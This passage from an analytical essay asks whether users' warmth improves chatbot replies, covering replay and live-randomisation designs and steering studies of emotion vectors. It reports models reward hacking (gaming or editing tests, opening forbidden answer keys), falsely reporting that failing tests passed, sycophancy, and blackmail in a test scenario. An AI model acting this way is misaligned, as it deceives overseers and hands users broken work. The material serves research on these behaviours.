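Selection can't bias the comparison within an opening, because both versions start from the same text, but it does affect which openings are in the sample. An opening from turn 10 exists only because the user stayed for ten turns, so late openings overrepresent patient people and long tasks. The SWE-WhatIf recordings come from developers who published their sessions, and Kim and colleagues used only those in which the user had objected to something.

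The average effect in a replay study depends on the mix of conversations in its log if warmth helps some conversations more than others. Suppose warmth adds six points when a conversation is going badly and nothing otherwise. The average effect would be 1.2 points in a log where 20% of the openings are going badly, and 2.4 points in one where 40% are. Reporting the two kinds of conversation separately would let readers apply the results to their own mix, as long as the log contains enough of each.

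The age of the log also limits what a replay can show. If a researcher sends openings from an old log to a new model, the context contains replies that the new model would not have written. The experiment then measures the effect of warmth on a model that is continuing another model's conversation.

### Assigning the tone during live conversations

A live experiment would not need old recordings or simulated users. Fresh and Shin recommend randomising what is sent at particular turns, which brings the random assignment closer to the message of interest. They borrow the idea from medical trials that assign patients to a treatment again at each stage of their care.

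To apply this to warmth, researchers would recruit people who agree to let a program reword their messages while they work on their own tasks with a chatbot. Each time a participant writes a message, the program prepares a warm and a plain version, picks one at random and sends it to the model. The participant then answers the model's reply however they like.

The program randomly chooses a warm or plain message at every turn, so people who left earlier can't bias the comparison of next replies. Those who remain at turn 6 may be unusually patient, but the program still splits them at random between the two kinds of message. The turn 6 result applies only to people who get that far.

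The program could also generate a reply to the version it didn't send and store it without showing it to anyone. Every live turn would then provide a matched pair, as in a replay.

To estimate the effect of constant warmth, the researcher should give some participants warm messages throughout and others plain ones throughout. If the program instead flips a coin at each of ten turns, only about one participant in 1,024 will get ten warm messages. Marginal structural models can also use the mixed conversations, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate the probability of each tone because the program set it.

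If the program adds thanks to a participant's message, the model may reply "You're very welcome!" to someone who never thanked it. The program could show participants the version it sent, but seeing the added thanks might change what they think of the reply, as it did in the experiment with suggested thank-you messages. It may be better to keep the rewording hidden and use friendly phrases that don't call for an answer.

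Hiding the rewording also lets researchers measure what participants type before the program changes it. If participants write more warmly after the model has received a warm version, the model's reply must have caused the difference, since nothing else they saw depended on the coin flip. Researchers could then use the same experiment to measure how a warm message affects the reply and whether that reply makes the user warmer.

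## By what route inside the model could a user's warmth act?

A replay can show that a warm message improves the next reply, but not how. Knowing the mechanism would help predict when the effect will recur. For example, if thanks worked by reducing something like desperation inside the model, they should help most after repeated failures and hardly at all on an easy first request.

For an explanation of this kind to be right, the user's tone has to change some internal state, and that state has to change the reply. Statisticians call such a state a *mediator*. Write $M(\text{warm})$ for the state after a warm message, $M(\text{plain})$ for the state after a plain one, and $Q(w, m)$ for the quality of the reply to message $w$ when the state is $m$. The part of the effect that runs through the state is

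$$E[Q(\text{plain}, M(\text{warm})) - Q(\text{plain}, M(\text{plain}))]$$

To measure the effect of warmth through the model's internal state, a researcher sends the plain message but replaces the model's activations with those the warm message would have produced. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes text.

Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time after a plain message, 74% after a warm one, and 71% after a plain one with the warm state copied in. Copying the state reproduces only one point of the four-point gain, so most of the effect depends on something else in the message.

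Two separate studies can't replace this experiment. One might find that thanking the model raises some internal measure, and the other that forcing an internal measure up improves the replies. But the two studies may have measured different states, or thanks may change the state too little to affect the replies. Most of the existing evidence comes from separate studies like these.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

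The journalist Casey Newton, whom Lee quotes, believes that a paper from Anthropic "lends scientific weight" to the theory that chatbots work better for people who are nice to them. In that paper, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes their method. They collected stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded the model's activations as it read them. For each emotion, they took the average activation over its stories and subtracted the average over the stories for the other emotions:

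$$v_{\text{emotion}} = \bar{h}_{\text{emotion}} - \bar{h}_{\text{others}}$$

The result is an *emotion vector*, a direction in the activations associated with that emotion. Researchers can use it to measure how strongly a text activates the concept. When a user asked about taking more Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*.

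Researchers can also *steer* the model by adding the vector to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues tried this on coding tasks that Claude couldn't solve honestly but could appear to solve by gaming the tests. One task was to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active as attempts failed. Claude then found a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't work for other lists.

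*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised the rate of this kind of cheating from 5% to 70%, while steering towards calm lowered it. Some of the cheating under desperation steering came with reasoning that looked calm and methodical, so a researcher can't reliably infer the model's internal state from its text.

These experiments show that changing the state changes the behaviour, but the researchers changed the activations directly instead of making a user kinder, so the results don't show that being nice improves the work. Positive emotions weren't uniformly helpful either. Steering with the "loving" vector increased sycophancy, so if a friendly user did activate that vector, we would expect the model to agree more rather than write better code. In a separate test of whether Claude would blackmail someone,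 steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common.

It can also be hard to tell whose emotion a vector represents. As Williams explains, Claude has one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, and it uses the same two sets for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. So if the "angry" vector becomes active while the model reads an insult, the vector may represent only the user's anger.

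### How far do ordinary messages move these states?

Steering can move a model's internal state much further than events in a conversation do. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, measured both effects in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They used Anthropic's method to build a vector for "task badness" from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. They then gave the model a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in 97% of runs, usually by editing the tests.

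| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

The steering dose in each case was a quarter of the overall size of the activations in one layer of the network. In ordinary runs, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of that size over the ten turns before the model cheated, an increase about a tenth as large as the dose.

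A dose half as large lowered cheating by 14 points on this task, and adding it raised cheating by 34 points on a second task. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the natural rise would account for about 3 points on the first task and 6 on the second. This is only a rough guess, because the steering changed one layer and a natural change may affect many. The natural rise followed failed tests, not unkind words, so it doesn't show how far a user's tone can move the state.

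Less cheating doesn't always mean better output. With twice the original dose, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed.

Jhaveri and colleagues came closer to a full test of mediation. They sent Google's Gemma 3 27B seven user messages that either rejected its answers or were neutral, then gave it a chance to break a rule, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. They used probes to measure frustration and desperation in the model's activations.

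| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of rejections on the probes | Frustration up 1.2 standard deviations, desperation up 1.4 |
| Effect of rejections on misbehaviour | Up from 49% to 65% |
| Association between the probes and misbehaviour | Odds about 1.3 times as high for each standard deviation |
| Effect of steering towards desperation | Misbehaviour down from 45% to 41% |

Rejection changed both the internal state and the behaviour, and the state predicted the behaviour. But steering towards desperation didn't increase misbehaviour, and steering in a random direction lowered it by the same four points. We would see this pattern if rejection affected the state and the behaviour separately. Almost all of the extra misbehaviour consisted of opening the answer key, and a model that has been told seven times that it is wrong has a reason to do that whether or not it is in anything like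 a desperate state.

Jhaveri and colleagues consider this only weak evidence against a causal role for desperation, because their steering doses were small. Even when steering works, it can exaggerate a state's normal effect. Williams describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues in which steering along a "preference" direction changed which tasks a model chose. But removing that direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it could evidently choose without it.

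Insults affect some internal measures. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a direction in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model. Anger and insults directed at the model scored 0.58 standard deviations above the average of the test scenarios, but users' insults to themselves scored only 0.12 above it. According to Jhaveri and colleagues' summary, text that raised this measure never led the models to choose an option that harmed the user. Steering the models along the direction made them choose it in 25% to 75% of trials.

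A stressful message can have the opposite effect from steering towards desperation. *Breaking Bad* and the Anthropic study both suggest that more desperation means more cheating, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini models cheated less at puzzle games when the prompt was more stressful. The most stressful prompt told them they would be replaced if they lost. These prompts may have failed to produce a desperate state, or they may have made the models more careful in some other way. We can't tell which without measuring the activations.

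### Thanks, abuse and functional wellbeing

All of these experiments used failure, rejection or hostility. The main evidence on kindness comes from *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. It examines "functional wellbeing", meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

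The researchers tested 56 models, mainly by giving each one transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asking which had made it "more happy / less sad". They used many such choices to calculate a score for each kind of conversation. The models also rated conversations from 1 to 7. The scores and ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 and agreed more closely in larger models.

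The Center for AI Safety reported that thanks and other kindness raised the scores, while berating the model, trying to jailbreak it and giving it tedious tasks lowered them. When the researchers gave models a way to end conversations, the models tended to use it more in low-scoring ones, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others.

So a user's tone affects what models report about a conversation and sometimes whether they continue it, but this doesn't show that thanks improve the work. Ren and colleagues also created "euphorics", inputs optimised to raise functional wellbeing as much as possible. *AI Wellbeing* reports that these did so "without hurting capabilities", which is evidence that higher wellbeing doesn't harm capabilities, but not that it improves replies.

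Comparisons between models don't suggest a benefit either. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* found that smaller models generally had higher wellbeing than larger ones from the same family. But larger and smaller models differ in so many ways that we can infer little from this about what happens when one model's wellbeing rises.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. Williams points out that models may learn during training which conversations are inappropriate. That judgement could lead a model to report feeling sad about an abusive conversation and to end it, without the model being in anything like an unpleasant state. Ren and colleagues found that a probe could predict the models' choices from their activations almost as well as the scores could. But they didn't steer the models along the direction the probe had found, so they didn't test whether that direction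 affects behaviour.

### A warm user and a warm model

Studies of warm models vary the friendliness of the model's replies, not the user's messages, though they are often cited in arguments about being nice to chatbots. They are relevant to user warmth only if friendly users get friendlier replies and those replies also differ in substance. In Deaconu and colleagues' coding study, the appeal to friendship tended to get friendlier replies but had no significant effect on whether the code worked.

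The best-known study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers trained five models to sound warmer, which meant writing replies that would lead users to infer good intentions. Ars Technica's *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* (2026) reports that the warmer models made more errors and were more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, particularly when users said they were sad.

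Training a model on new examples can make it forget other things, whatever the tone of the examples. The Oxford researchers used 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with the replies rewritten to be warmer. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued that a fair test also needs models trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. They trained three small models on three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations: one with the original replies, one with warm replies, and one with replies whose tone was adapted to each subject.

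| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Factual recall, Qwen3 8B | 54% | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| Factual recall, DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% | 37% |
| Honesty, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 34% | 42% | 70% |
| Honesty, Qwen3 8B | 31% | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| Honesty, DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 42% | 57% | 72% |

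The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Shi and colleagues also used the Oxford study's other two benchmarks, which cover common misconceptions and medical knowledge. Across the four tests and three models, training on warm replies led to better scores than training on the original ones seven times, worse scores four times and the same score once. In this experiment, most of the damage came from the conversations themselves, not from making the replies warmer.

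This doesn't show how much of the Oxford result has the same cause. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, which could have caused more forgetting, and only one of their three models was in the Oxford study.

The paper's own results also suggest that warmth can reduce honesty. A second experiment used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, and most of the other losses shrank or disappeared. But with warm replies to everything, honesty still fell in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, 31% to 22% in Qwen and 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. With a tone adapted to the task, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%. The adapted version used a firm tone for examples about sycophancy, so its higher scores may be due to firmness rather than the absence of warmth. Either way, the abstract's claim that "warmth is not the root cause" is too strong where honesty is concerned.

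Shi and colleagues also varied the user's tone by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions. They gave these questions to Llama, DeepSeek and the versions of both from the second experiment. Averaged over the four emotions, honesty rose by 5 to 24 points. Resistance to sycophancy also rose, usually slightly. The Oxford researchers, however, had found that a user's sadness made warm models agree more with false beliefs. The two studies measured agreement differently, which may explain the conflict.

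The happy remarks come closest to what a warm user would write, although a user can be happy without being friendly to the model. They generally reduced accuracy the least, but in all six models they led to the lowest or joint-lowest rate of safe replies. The original Llama's rate fell by 6.5 points.

Another way to make a model warmer is to have it play an agreeable character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In 4,950 prompts, a user stated an opinion and asked the model to agree. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87, and was negative in GPT-OSS 20B, at -0.48.

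Yet playing a character usually made the models less sycophantic. Llama agreed with 36% of the opinions when it played no character, but with only 5% on average when it played one. So the correlation describes differences between characters, and doesn't show that a friendlier version of the ordinary assistant would agree more. Some of the opinions may also have deserved agreement.

Steering experiments show a similar asymmetry. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for roles such as a skeptic and a judge. In two models, the best of the critical roles achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a vector built for that purpose. Steering towards conformist roles had weak and inconsistent effects. It may therefore be easier to make a model less sycophantic by making it critical than to make it more sycophantic by making it agreeable.

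### Routes that need no emotion

A user's warmth could change the replies without affecting anything like an emotion in the model. For example, the model might imitate the style of its training text, which is how Microsoft explains why courtesy should help.

Imitation and emotion vectors partly overlap as explanations. Anthropic's researchers think that models develop emotion representations because predicting human writing requires them, such as predicting what an angry customer will say next. Researchers could still separate the two explanations by comparing messages that are formal but cold with messages that are sloppy but affectionate. If the formal, cold messages got better answers, register would be a more likely cause than warmth. Holding the emotion vectors at the same level in both conditions would make the test stronger.

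Another route is the feedback or instructions that often come with a change of tone. Researchers can give the same information in a neutral sentence, such as "The last answer was correct", and check whether adding praise makes a further difference.

An instruction to be warm can itself have unexpected effects. When Shi and colleagues told Llama to be warm, without any training, its score on a maths test rose from 39% to 65%. They think the detailed prompt may have given it a useful structure for reasoning. The same prompt halved its score on a medical reasoning test, from 43% to 22%, so a general boost from warmth is unlikely to explain the maths result.

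Warmth might also act through reply length, since tone changed length much more than accuracy in Kumar and Dobariya's single-prompt tests. But adjusting for length in a regression isn't a safe way to test this, because hard tasks also produce long replies. Among replies of equal length, the tasks in warm and plain messages may no longer be equally difficult. A better test is to assign length limits at random and check whether the effect of tone changes with them.

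An internal state can also affect the result partly by changing the length of a run. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues moderately reduced task badness in Qwen, the runs without cheating kept making honest attempts up to the submission limit. When they increased it, the model gave up on honest attempts sooner. If a warm message had an effect similar to the reduction on a task the model could solve, the model might succeed because it kept trying for longer. An analysis that held the number of attempts fixed would then miss the benefit.
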